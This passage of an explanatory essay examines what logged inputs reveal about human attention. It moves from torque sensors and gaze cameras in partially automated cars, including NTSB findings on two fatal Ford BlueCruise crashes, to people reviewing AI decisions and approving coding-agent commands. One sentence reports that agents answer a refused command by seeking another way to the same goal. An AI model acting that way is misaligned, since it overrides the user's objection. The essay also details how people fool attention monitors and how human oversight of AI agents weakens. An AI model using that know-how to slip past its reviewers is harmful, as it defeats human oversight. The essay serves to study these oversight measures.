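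This weakens the input as evidence even if nobody intends to cheat. As a made-up example, suppose a driver is attentive in 80 per cent of all one-minute periods. In a car without automation, well-timed steering corrections appear in 90 per cent of the attentive periods and 30 per cent of the others. If we observe such corrections, the probability that the driver was attentive is

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.92

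Now suppose the car steers itself and asks for a tug whenever it has detected none for a while. Attentive drivers supply one in 95 per cent of periods and inattentive drivers in 90 per cent. After a tug, the probability is

(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.81

Our estimate of the probability that the driver is attentive was already 80 per cent before we observed anything, so a tug on the wheel barely changes it. A missing tug changes it more, lowering it to 67 per cent, because inattentive drivers fail to supply one twice as often as attentive drivers. Reminders can therefore still help to find a driver who has collapsed or is fast asleep, much like the vigilance button in a train.

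The timing of an input also matters. A tug two seconds after a flashing light shows that the driver noticed the light, but a tug shortly before the light is due may come from a driver who has learned the interval. Steering that corrects the car's own mistake, as on the Mountain View driver's earlier trips, is much better evidence of attention, because the road required it and no alert prompted it.

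### Do reminders keep drivers engaged?

Tesla defended its approach in a statement quoted by Fortune (2019), saying that data from billions of miles showed that drivers using Autopilot were safer than those driving without assistance. Consumer Reports also quotes the company as saying that the system repeatedly reminds drivers of their responsibility and prevents them from using Autopilot if they ignore the warnings.

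The safety comparison depends on where people drive. Drivers use partial automation mostly on motorways, which Mueller and colleagues note have the lowest fatal crash rate of any road type. Suppose there is one crash per million miles on motorways and three on other roads, whether or not Autopilot is on. If 90 per cent of miles with Autopilot are on motorways, and 40 per cent of miles without it are, the overall rates are 1.2 and 2.2 crashes per million miles. Autopilot would appear to prevent 45 per cent of crashes even though it had no effect. Even a fair comparison would measure the whole system, including automatic steering and speed control, and wouldn't show what the reminders contributed.

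There is better evidence that reminders change behaviour. Drivers in Mueller's study whose hands were off the wheel put one back after 2.6 seconds on average. Longer warning sequences became rarer, and lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, although a single driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The study concludes that such safeguards can shape behaviour and that lockouts deter prolonged misuse. The NTSB also cites an NHTSA experiment in which prompting drivers after 2 seconds of disengagement kept them more attentive than prompting them after 7.

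The reminders in Mueller's study affected drivers' hands much more than their attention. The share of time with no hands on the wheel fell from 48 per cent before a silent reminder to 35 per cent after it. Time spent on unrelated activities fell only from 26 to 23 per cent, and time spent looking at the road also fell slightly, from 77 to 74 per cent.

Reminders also don't stop drivers from disengaging as they get used to the automation. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an earlier month-long study of Volvo's Pilot Assist, in which drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end as at the beginning. By then they were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

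This evidence doesn't rule out the makers' claim that drivers would be even less attentive without reminders. Everyone in Mueller's study received reminders, so the study had no comparison group. A direct test would randomly assign different reminder intervals to otherwise identical cars and measure where the drivers looked throughout each trip, since counting touches of the wheel would mostly measure how well they had learned the intervals.

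## Does watching the eyes settle the question?

A driver can keep a hand on the wheel without looking at the road, so several carmakers now point a camera at the driver's face. Software estimates where the driver is looking and, in some cars, how far the eyelids have closed. This is better evidence of attention than steering torque, but it doesn't directly show that a driver facing the road is taking it in and would react if the automation failed.

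In early 2024, two Ford drivers hit stationary vehicles at motorway speed while their cars' software classified them as attentive. Each was driving a 2022 Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, a partial automation system for hands-free driving on approved motorways. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs both crashes, largely from data that Ford chose to record.

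### How the camera classifies a driver

The Mach-E's camera sits on the steering column and follows the driver's head and eyes. The software assigns each look to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instruments, the central screen or the footwell. Only looks at the windscreen count as attentive. If the driver looks elsewhere for five continuous seconds, the car displays a warning. It adds a chime straight away unless the driver is looking at the instruments, where the message appears. If the driver still doesn't look up, the alerts become more urgent and the car eventually brakes.

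The five-second count restarts whenever the camera detects a look at the windscreen, even one of 0.2 seconds. A driver could therefore look down for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this for the whole trip without an alert, although their eyes would be off the road 96 per cent of the time.

The camera's estimate of gaze direction can be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees, according to the NTSB. At a distance of 100 metres, that is about 7 metres, or the width of two lanes. The camera can usually detect that a driver is facing the road, but not whether they are looking at the car ahead or the one in the next lane.

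Ford did not design this camera system to detect drowsiness or impairment. Its separate drowsiness warning is based on variability in steering and works only while the driver is steering. When BlueCruise steered these cars, neither system could detect drowsiness. Cameras in some other cars do measure eyelid closure, although PERCLOS has limits too.

### San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the centre lane. The Honda's driver died. His blood alcohol level was about four times the Texas limit, which may be why he had stopped. The road was straight and lit, and the Ford driver could have seen the Honda for about 12 seconds before the crash.

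The car was unlikely to stop in time on its own, so avoiding the crash depended on the driver. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control did not slow for stationary vehicles, because Ford was worried about false alarms from signs and bridges. Automatic emergency braking was switched on but did not activate.

The camera system recorded where he looked in the last five seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Direction of gaze | Duration (seconds) |
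|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 1.4 |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 1.6 |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 1.0 |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 |

He glanced at the road three times, for one second in total. Each glance restarted the five-second count, so the car gave no alert in this period. The software rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

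The three glances were too short to be much use. The NTSB identifies looming, the apparent growth of an object as it gets closer, as the main cue that the Honda was stationary. At this speed, a car 1.8 metres wide takes up about 0.86 degrees of the driver's view when it is 3.6 seconds away, and 0.96 degrees by the end of a 0.4-second glance. The driver would have had to notice that 0.1-degree difference to tell the Honda from a car moving at his own speed.

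He also had little time to stop. Braking at 1 g, which the NTSB considers achievable for a car like this on a dry, level road, takes about 57 metres from 74.7 mph. If he needed two seconds to react, he would have covered another 67 metres first. To stop in time, he would have had to notice the Honda about 3.7 seconds before impact, just before the first glance in the table. Swerving might still have been possible after that.

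The car had alerted him twice for looking away, 29 and 8 seconds before impact. At the second alert, the Honda was about 270 metres ahead and in plain view. He presumably looked up, because the alerts did not escalate, but within three seconds he was looking at the central screen again. An alert can get a driver to look back at the road, but it can't make him look long enough to see what is there.

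The driver told police that he was following directions to a charging station. He later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road". The NTSB concluded that the screen had distracted him and that he had relied too much on the automation. It found no sign that he was drunk or tired, but could not get the records for his second phone.

Earlier in the trip, BlueCruise twice switched from hands-free to hands-required mode and displayed a message to hold the wheel. Both times, the car detected torque from him within two seconds. Those records end five and a half minutes before the crash, so they show that he could respond to a message then, but not whether he was paying attention later.

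The steering record before impact could also mislead an analyst. The wheel angle changed slightly in the last five seconds, as it might if a driver were making small corrections, but the driver neither steered nor braked. The NTSB attributes the movements to BlueCruise keeping the car in its lane.

### Philadelphia

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. One had broken down, and the driver of the other had stopped to help. Both drivers died. The Ford was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit.

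This time, the camera system recorded the driver's gaze as on the windscreen for all of the last five seconds and rated her attentive with high confidence. It also saved a photograph from two seconds before impact, which showed her sitting upright with her eyes open and her forearms apparently resting on the wheel. The edge of a dark, rectangular object that looked like a phone was visible in her left hand.

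In November 2024, NTSB investigators tested whether a phone in that position could cause the system to misjudge where a driver was looking. They put a driver of similar height in a parked Mach-E, matched his posture to the photograph and had him hold a phone above the steering wheel. When he looked at the phone, the software classified him as looking at the windscreen, whether he held it upright or sideways. When he put the phone away and looked at a marker on top of the wheel, the software correctly classified him as looking at the instruments.

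The camera on the steering column faces the driver, so it can't see most of a phone held above the wheel. It measures gaze direction, and a phone half a metre away can lie in the same direction as the road. A person's eyes turn inwards by about 7 degrees in total to focus on something that close, but that would be hard to detect reliably with a tracker that can be wrong by 4.1 degrees.

The test used one driver in one parked car, which was enough to show that the error was possible but not that the Philadelphia driver was reading her phone. The NTSB calls phone use likely, but her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and investigators could not examine the phone for other activity.

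She had also been drinking. A hospital test about three and a half hours after the crash measured 0.126 grams of alcohol per decilitre of serum, the liquid part of blood. Dividing by 1.2 converts this to an estimated 0.105 for whole blood. People eliminate roughly 0.01 to 0.025 grams per decilitre an hour, so the NTSB estimated her level at the time of the crash at 0.14 to 0.19. The legal limit in Pennsylvania is 0.08. A later test also found cannabis, which could have worsened the impairment.

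If there had been no phone and she had watched the road for all five seconds, the camera's "attentive" rating would have been correct, but she would still have been drunk. The rating did not measure how quickly she could recognise a stopped car or decide to brake.

It is also hard to tell how much time she had. On the curved road, she could have seen the stopped cars for about five seconds at 71 mph, or almost eight at the 45 mph speed limit. A car ahead of her swerved around them and may have hidden them until late. The NTSB concluded that she had adequate opportunity to respond, but its argument relies partly on how much time she would have had at the speed limit. Her failure to brake is therefore slightly weaker evidence of inattention than the San Antonio driver's.

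The car alerted her 26 seconds before the crash, and three seconds after the alert it recorded her eyes as back on the road. The NTSB suggests that she then held the phone where it would not trigger another alert. Whether or not she did this deliberately, drivers can learn to avoid alerts from a camera, much as the Tesla drivers learned to avoid alerts from a torque sensor.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
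|---|---|---|
| Last alert for looking away | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Time with gaze classified as on the road, last 5 seconds | 1 second | 5 seconds |
| Software's rating of the driver | Attentive, medium to high confidence | Attentive, high confidence |
| Contact with the wheel in the photograph | None | Forearms apparently resting on it |
| Braking or steering by the driver | None | None |

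### Looking without seeing

In both crashes, the driver was probably looking away from the road. It is harder for a camera to detect a driver who is looking at the road but doesn't notice a hazard, or notices it and doesn't act.

People can notice a lot in a short look if they expect to see something. The NTSB cites a 2019 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, who showed participants brief video clips of driving, half of which contained a hazard. Younger participants needed about a quarter of a second to reach 80 per cent accuracy, and older ones about 0.45 seconds. In a 2022 experiment by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, only 1 per cent of the clips contained a hazard, and participants missed 57 per cent of the hazards.

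The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first is an accuracy across all clips and the second counts only the missed hazards. Watching clips is also different from driving. But a stopped car on a quiet motorway at night is closer to the second experiment, so a driver could easily miss it with a 0.4-second glance that might be enough in heavy traffic.

How long a driver looked away before looking back at the road also matters. In a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens, a hazard appeared only after the driver had looked back at the road, about 2.5 seconds from a collision. After looks inside the car of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers responded in 1.5 seconds on average and never crashed. After looks of more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and crashed more often. A camera that measured only the current direction of gaze would not have distinguished the two cases, because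 in both the driver was looking at the road when the hazard appeared.

These participants were driving manually. With automation, drivers may also see an approaching hazard but expect the car to respond to it. The NTSB cites work by Victor and colleagues on this problem. A camera could record these drivers' gaze perfectly and still give no warning, because their mistake is about what the car will do.

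Mental distraction is no easier to detect. A mental task can narrow a driver's gaze, so a system that only counts glances away from the road could rate a mentally busy driver as more attentive than one who is checking the mirrors. A system could instead flag an unusually narrow gaze, but cruise control can also change where people look.

### Would a stricter rule have helped?

Some of the Ford system's faults have fairly simple remedies. Euro NCAP includes the following criteria for driver monitoring in its ratings, as summarised by the NTSB:

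- The system must give an alert when the driver looks away from the road for more than 3 seconds.
- It must detect repeated shorter looks that add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. Only a look at the road of 2 seconds resets the count.
- It must detect phone use, including a phone held in certain positions at the sides of the steering wheel.

The second criterion addresses the pattern seen in San Antonio. The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. This estimate adds the two long looks that triggered the alerts, each lasting 5 or 8 seconds, to the 4 seconds in the final period. Both totals are well above Euro NCAP's 10 seconds.

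The timing makes this less clear, however. The first alert came 29 seconds before impact, so most of the look that triggered it happened before the last 30 seconds. The looks the NTSB counted add up to only 10 to 13 seconds within that period. But a monitoring system would keep a running count. If neither long look was followed by a 2-second look at the road, that count would have reached 10 seconds between 14 and 8 seconds before impact.

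We don't know if that condition was met. There were at least 13 seconds between the first alert and the start of the second long look, and the driver may well have watched the road for two of them, which would have reset the count to zero. He could also have reset it in the three seconds after the second alert, before the detailed gaze record begins. The final four seconds of looking away would then have been too few to trigger a warning.

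The 3-second limit would have had a more certain effect. It would have moved the second alert from 8 seconds before the crash to 10 if he had been looking away for 5 seconds, or to 13 if he had been looking away for 8. But he had a clear view of the Honda when the actual alert came, so an earlier one might not have saved anyone unless it kept his eyes on the road for longer.

Even the stricter criteria allow a lot of inattention. A driver who repeatedly looks away for 2.9 seconds and then at the road for 2 seconds never reaches either limit, despite having their eyes off the road 59 per cent of the time. A longer reset would catch more of this behaviour but would also produce more alerts for drivers who are checking mirrors or instruments. The Tesla drivers in Mueller's study looked at the road or mirrors about 77 per cent of the time just before their reminders. At that rate, a driver looks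 away for about 7 seconds in 30, which is below Euro NCAP's limit of 10.

The phone criterion might not have covered the Philadelphia case. It lists positions from 9 to 11 o'clock and from 1 to 3 o'clock on the wheel, below the driver's view through the windscreen. The Philadelphia driver seems to have held the object at the top of the wheel, in line with the road. A second camera mounted higher could detect a phone in that position, but improving the gaze calculation from the existing camera might not be enough to detect it.

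Euro NCAP's criteria affect a car's rating, but European Union law also requires a distraction warning. The requirement has applied to new models since 2024 and to all new cars since July 2026. The system has to monitor the driver's gaze during both manual driving and partial automation.

The United States has no comparable standard. In letters of 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) recommended that NHTSA require monitoring systems that add up short looks away from the road over a longer period, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and time alerts to keep looks away short. The NTSB made the same request to Ford for its new vehicles and asked both for a reply within 90 days. NHTSA has been researching ways to test driver monitoring and told the NTSB that it has the expertise to write a standard by itself.

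Ford told the press that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*) and said it would seriously consider the recommendations. Its statement is compatible with the NTSB's findings, since the camera system worked as designed and the NTSB criticized the design.

According to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*, Ford's research in 2018 and 2019 found that some drivers stopped paying attention to the road or did not respond to warnings to take over. Ford told the newspaper that it had improved the displays and messages before launch, and that its system is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention. That safety claim does not cover the inattentive drivers the camera is meant to detect.

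The crash cars ran the original version of BlueCruise. Dnistran's *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* gives the latest version as 1.4, so some of these faults may no longer apply to new cars. Two crashes are also few compared with a billion miles, but these figures don't give a reliable crash rate. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from a post on an owners' forum and of the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB, and the NTSB suspects that reports of crashes involving partial automation are incomplete.

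### What control inputs add to a camera

A camera measures where a driver is looking, but a carmaker needs to know whether the driver would take over correctly and in time, which researchers call takeover readiness. Readiness depends on what the driver has noticed, how alert they are, whether their hands are free and what they expect the car to do. Each sensor covers only part of this, so combining several seems sensible.

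BlueCruise already monitors both gaze and steering torque in its hands-required mode. If it detects no torque for 15 seconds, it displays a warning. In hands-free mode, it needs torque only when the driver first switches the system on.

Combining sensors helps most when they fail in different situations. Suppose a camera misses 20 per cent of inattentive periods and a wheel sensor misses 50 per cent. If these errors are independent, both sensors will miss only 10 per cent of the periods. But if every period the camera misses involves someone leaning on the wheel to hold a phone, the wheel sensor will miss those too, and the combined system will still miss 20 per cent. In the Philadelphia photograph, the posture that hid the phone from the camera also put the driver's forearms on the wheel, which a wheel sensor might have registered as engagement.

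Braking and steering are more informative when the driver is responding to something on the road. If a driver eases off because a lorry is about to pull out, and does so before the automation reacts, they must have seen the lorry and decided not to leave it to the car. Gaze alone can't establish either. Gaze and control records are most useful together, because the camera can show that the driver looked at the road before acting, and the action shows that the look had some effect.

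But such actions are rare when the automation is working well. If a stopped car requires a response and the driver makes none, that is strong evidence of inattention, but it comes too late for a warning. A useful record also needs to separate the driver's torque from the motor's. Wheel angle alone could not show whether the driver was steering in San Antonio, where the car was making the small corrections.

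The car also has to keep such a record long enough. The camera system in each Ford stored detailed gaze data for only the last five seconds. In San Antonio, the module that should have saved road images and sensor detections stored nothing about the crash. The NTSB needed Ford's help to retrieve and decrypt the camera data. US rules do not require carmakers to record how partial automation was operating, and the NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require it, including records of alerts to the driver and faults in the monitoring system.

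Carmakers could also give attentive drivers more to do. The NTSB cites work by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura on systems that share the steering with the driver. These systems hold the lane less precisely and yield to a lighter force on the wheel, so the driver can feel the car wander and correct it. The NTSB says this improves engagement, but only in systems that require hands on the wheel. It should also make the steering record more informative, because the driver again has errors to correct.

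## What can logged inputs show about a person reviewing an AI system's decisions?

A driver on a straight simulated road makes about 1.1 steering adjustments per second, or 165 in two and a half minutes. Someone who spends the same time reading an AI system's report and then clicks "approve" produces one logged input, or a few more if the software also records scrolling and opened files.

Those few inputs also carry less information. If the AI system works well, "approve" is the correct response most of the time, so reviewers mostly press the same button whether or not they read the decisions. Reviewers also have no continuous error to correct, as drivers do when a car starts to drift and would leave its lane within seconds. A loan decision doesn't change while it waits for review, and a mistake in it may not be discovered for months.

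Response times are harder to interpret in review work than in the laboratory. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments show their targets only briefly, while a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. A document under review also stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. In the psychomotor vigilance test, a response after three seconds is clearly late, but reviewers set their own pace, so there is no set time after which a decision is late.

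### What a review log can record

Software can log several signals without giving the reviewer any extra work. Each one has an explanation that involves attention and another that doesn't.

| Signal | Explanation with attention | Explanation without attention |
|---|---|---|
| Short time per decision | The case is simple or familiar | The reviewer approves without reading |
| Long time per decision | The reviewer is working through a hard case | The reviewer is doing something else |
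| High approval rate | The AI system is usually right | The reviewer approves out of habit |
| Evidence opened | The reviewer is checking it | The software requires a click on it |
| Few edits | Nothing needs changing | The reviewer misses the errors |
| Few interruptions | The work is going well | Nobody is watching |

To judge from a signal whether a reviewer was paying attention, an analyst needs to know how often attentive and inattentive reviewers each produce it. A few signals are almost impossible for an attentive reviewer to produce.

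### Why a quick approval is better evidence than a slow one

At 240 words a minute, a 600-word report takes 150 seconds to read. A reviewer who approves it four seconds after opening it has had time to read about 16 words, so the log shows that they didn't read the report, unless they had already seen it somewhere else. A longer delay doesn't show that they did read it, because a reviewer can leave a report open for 150 seconds or more without reading it.

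Suppose a hypothetical reviewer approves 100 such reports. They read 60 of them, taking at least two minutes each time. They approve another 30 within ten seconds without reading them, and leave the last 10 open and unread for several minutes while they answer email before approving them. All 30 quick approvals are for unread reports, and 60 of the 70 slow approvals (86 per cent) are for reports the reviewer read.

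Now suppose the employer disables the "approve" button for the first two minutes of each review. The reviewer waits before approving the 40 unread reports, much as a driver nudges the wheel to pass the car's attention check. All 100 approvals are now slow, and the reviewer read 60 per cent of those reports, the same as the overall share. Review time therefore no longer helps show whether the reviewer read a report.

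Forcing people to wait may not improve their work either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues made people respond more slowly when searching pictures for rare targets, but this didn't help them find more targets.

### Doctors who spent a second on each claim

In 2023 the American news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had denied more than 300,000 payment claims in two months. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, far too little time to read it. According to company documents and former employees, an algorithm compared the patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. Doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

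At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. At that rate, this would have taken about 40 hours. One minute on each claim would have taken about 2,000 hours, far more than anyone works in two months.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say doctors could reject claims without examining them. The company also said its reviews take place after treatment and so don't deny anyone care. It did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers.

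If the figures are right, they are strong evidence that the doctors' signatures added no medical judgement, but they don't show how many of the denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who helped create the system, said it identified claims the company had a right to deny. In the one case ProPublica followed from start to finish, an outside doctor found that a blood test Cigna had refused to pay for was medically necessary, and Cigna paid. Few denials were likely to reach an outside doctor, because Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal.

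ProPublica later reported that a congressional committee had asked Cigna for documents. The committee's chair noted that patients in the company's Medicare Advantage plans, a type of insurance for older Americans, appealed about one in five denied requests for procedures, and that about 80 per cent of the denials they appealed were overturned. But those denials came from a different process, and people with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal. Two Cigna members have also sued over the system. According to The Hospitalist, they allege that it breaks a California rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review.

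The 1.2 seconds is an average, and batch signing makes it hard to interpret for any single claim. One former doctor said it took about 10 seconds to submit 50 claims. If the software logs only the time of submission, the record shows an average of 0.2 seconds per claim, even if the doctor paused over one of them.

### When faster reviews are better

Review times that are long enough for some reading are much weaker evidence of how carefully a person reviewed. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can issue when the defendant doesn't respond. They did this with and without an AI assistant that cited the relevant documents. The assistant reduced review time by 24 to 34 per cent, although the saving was not statistically significant for two of the requirements. Accuracy also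 improved, so a manager who judged the reviews by time alone would have mistaken the more accurate ones for careless ones.

The experiment compared people with different tools, so it doesn't show whether faster reviews were worse among people with the same tool. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) compared response times within one task. Judges saw pairs of texts, one from each of two groups of writers, and chose the one that seemed more human. The fastest quarter of responses, which took less than 10.6 seconds, split almost evenly between the groups. Judges who took longer were more likely to prefer one group's texts.

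Expanding a text may also have affected which one judges preferred. They preferred that group's text 54 per cent of the time overall, and 64 per cent of the time in the 92 responses where they had expanded just one of the two texts. With so few responses, a difference of this size could be due to chance, and judges probably expanded texts that already interested them. The task was also about style, so it doesn't show that people who read for longer catch more factual errors.

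A log is easier to interpret when the reviewer hasn't opened the evidence than when they have. If a decision depends on a patient's file and nobody has opened it, the reviewer can't have checked that file for this decision. A reviewer who has opened the file may still not have read it.

### What a high approval rate means

Coding agents are AI systems that write software, edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Many ask for permission before acting, and each approval or refusal goes into a log. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans for whole tasks.

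Anthropic takes the 97 per cent approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, while acknowledging that most requests are probably safe and routine. But the approval rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations. If 1 per cent of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent, only one point less than someone who approves everything. Over 100 requests, there is a 37 per cent chance that none are bad and the two reviewers have identical records.

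The lower approval rate for plans doesn't prove that users read them more carefully, either. A plan involves many more choices than a single command, so users have much more to disagree with. They may reject a plan that contains no error because they prefer another approach.

The log also leaves out some commands. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without asking for approval. Two users may therefore have the same approval rate even though one reviewed every command and the other reviewed only those their rules didn't cover.

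### An experiment with dangerous commands

To find out whether people catch bad requests, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a specially built coding environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused the request.

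Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This fits the vigilance decrement, but testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests, which would exaggerate the decline.

Anthropic published these results to promote an automatic alternative to human review, so it stood to benefit from a low figure. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. But they knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

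If real users performed like the testers, an approval would be very weak evidence that a request was safe. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 requests are dangerous, and users approve 86.4 per cent of those and 97 per cent of the rest. About 9 in every 10,000 approved requests would still be dangerous.

Sometimes even an attentive user can't judge a request from what the screen shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports about AI agents and found that user review played a part in 105. In 31 of them, the request displayed a command without showing what it would do to the user's files. For example, a short command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains, even if that code is harmful.

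*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because it can also come from habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work. Refusals can be misleading too, because agents are designed to respond by looking for another way to reach the same goal, even if the user objected to the goal rather than the particular command. If the user refuses one command and then gives in to an alternative, the log shows one refusal and one approval, although the user never wanted the result.

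### Interruptions and edits

Experienced users check fewer individual actions in advance but step in more often while the agent is working. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports these figures for its coding agent, where a turn is the work the agent does before it stops:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs without asking for approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
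| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic suggests that experienced users still oversee the agent, but differently, by letting it work and intervening when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but there is a simpler explanation for part of the increase in interruptions. Users who turn off approval requests can no longer refuse a bad action when asked, so they have to interrupt the agent instead. The same number of objections would then produce more interruptions, without any increase in attention. The Decoder, a technology news site, reads the same data as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

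Users also often interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to give the agent missing technical information or correct it. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic used its own AI model to sort the interruptions into these categories.

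The number of interventions can fall because the AI system has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Without the success rate, an analyst could have mistaken the drop in interventions for declining attention.

Once a user has turned approval requests off, a log with no input from them doesn't show whether they are following the work or have stepped away, just as a motionless steering wheel doesn't show whether the driver is watching the road.

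Edits seem more promising, because people usually need a reason to change something. *EduPanel* (2026) tested this with experts who reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. The experts could revise their own ratings and stated how far they agreed with the AI's. They revised 21 per cent of the 312 ratings where the AI's output contained a planted error, and 17 per cent of the 960 where it was correct.

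Planted errors made up about 25 per cent of all these cases and about 29 per cent of the cases with a revision, so a revision is only weak evidence that the AI was wrong. Asking the experts directly gave stronger evidence, as they expressed clear disagreement with 44 per cent of the planted errors and 10 per cent of the correct outputs. If planted errors also made up about 25 per cent of the outputs they rated, about 59 per cent of the clear disagreements were with planted errors.

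The experts often noticed a problem without changing their own ratings. A log of revisions would not have shown this, so a lack of edits doesn't prove a lack of attention. But even when asked directly, the experts missed more than half of the planted errors. They caught 51 per cent of the false positives and only 40 per cent of the false negatives, perhaps because it is harder to notice that something is missing.

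### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design each system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Organisations that use these systems must assign competent, trained people to oversee them, as the website SAIG outlines.

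The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately verified it, with some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. The second check adds little, though, if both people misjudge the same cases, just as combining a camera with a wheel sensor adds little if both fail in the same situations.

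These duties don't apply yet. According to the *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, lawmakers have delayed them until 2 December 2027 for many of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

Article 14 requires a design that makes oversight possible, but it sets no minimum review time, maximum approval rate or test that an overseer must pass. An overseer could have all the right information and controls and still approve each decision within four seconds. An organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers catch errors has to measure that separately.

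### Test items in airport screening

Most review logs record what the reviewer decided but not what the right decision was. To fill this gap, someone can place a known error or target, called a seeded test item, in the reviewer's ordinary work and record whether the reviewer catches it.

Airports have done this for years. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe how it works:

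1. The X-ray machine scans a passenger's bag as usual.
2. In some bags, the software adds a stored image of a gun, knife, bomb or other threat.
3. The security officer, or screener, decides whether the bag contains a threat.
4. The software reveals the test and records a hit or a miss.

A screener's hit rate is the share of test threats they catch. Under European rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they return to the job if their hit rate falls below a minimum. At the European airport in the study, the average hit rate was 88 per cent. Earlier studies found about 80 or 90 per cent.

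Unlike a count of approvals, a hit rate measures what the job requires, which is finding threats. Waiting longer or opening more images raises it only if that helps the screener find more threats. But a screener could get a perfect hit rate by flagging every bag, so the airport also has to track false alarms.

### Why people miss rare targets

Test threats also make targets less rare, and people miss a larger share of targets when they are rare. In experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of images did. This is partly because people get used to answering "nothing there". *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people give this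 answer more readily, more quickly and after looking at fewer objects.

Real targets can be even rarer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate well below 1 per cent in cancer screening and airport baggage checks. Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare, although not in every study. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no such increase, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

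If reviewing AI decisions works the same way, a reviewer will miss a larger share of errors as the AI system improves, though fewer errors may get through overall. Using Wolfe's figures, a system that errs in half of 1,000 cases makes 500 errors, of which the reviewer misses 35, or 7 per cent. A system that errs in 1 per cent of cases makes 10 errors, of which the reviewer misses 3, or 30 per cent. The reviewer therefore contributes less with the better system than their record with the worse one would suggest.

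This is an extrapolation, because finding a knife in a picture differs from finding a false statement in a report. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands, but each tester saw only one, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the rarity of the commands contributed to the misses.

### How many test items are enough?

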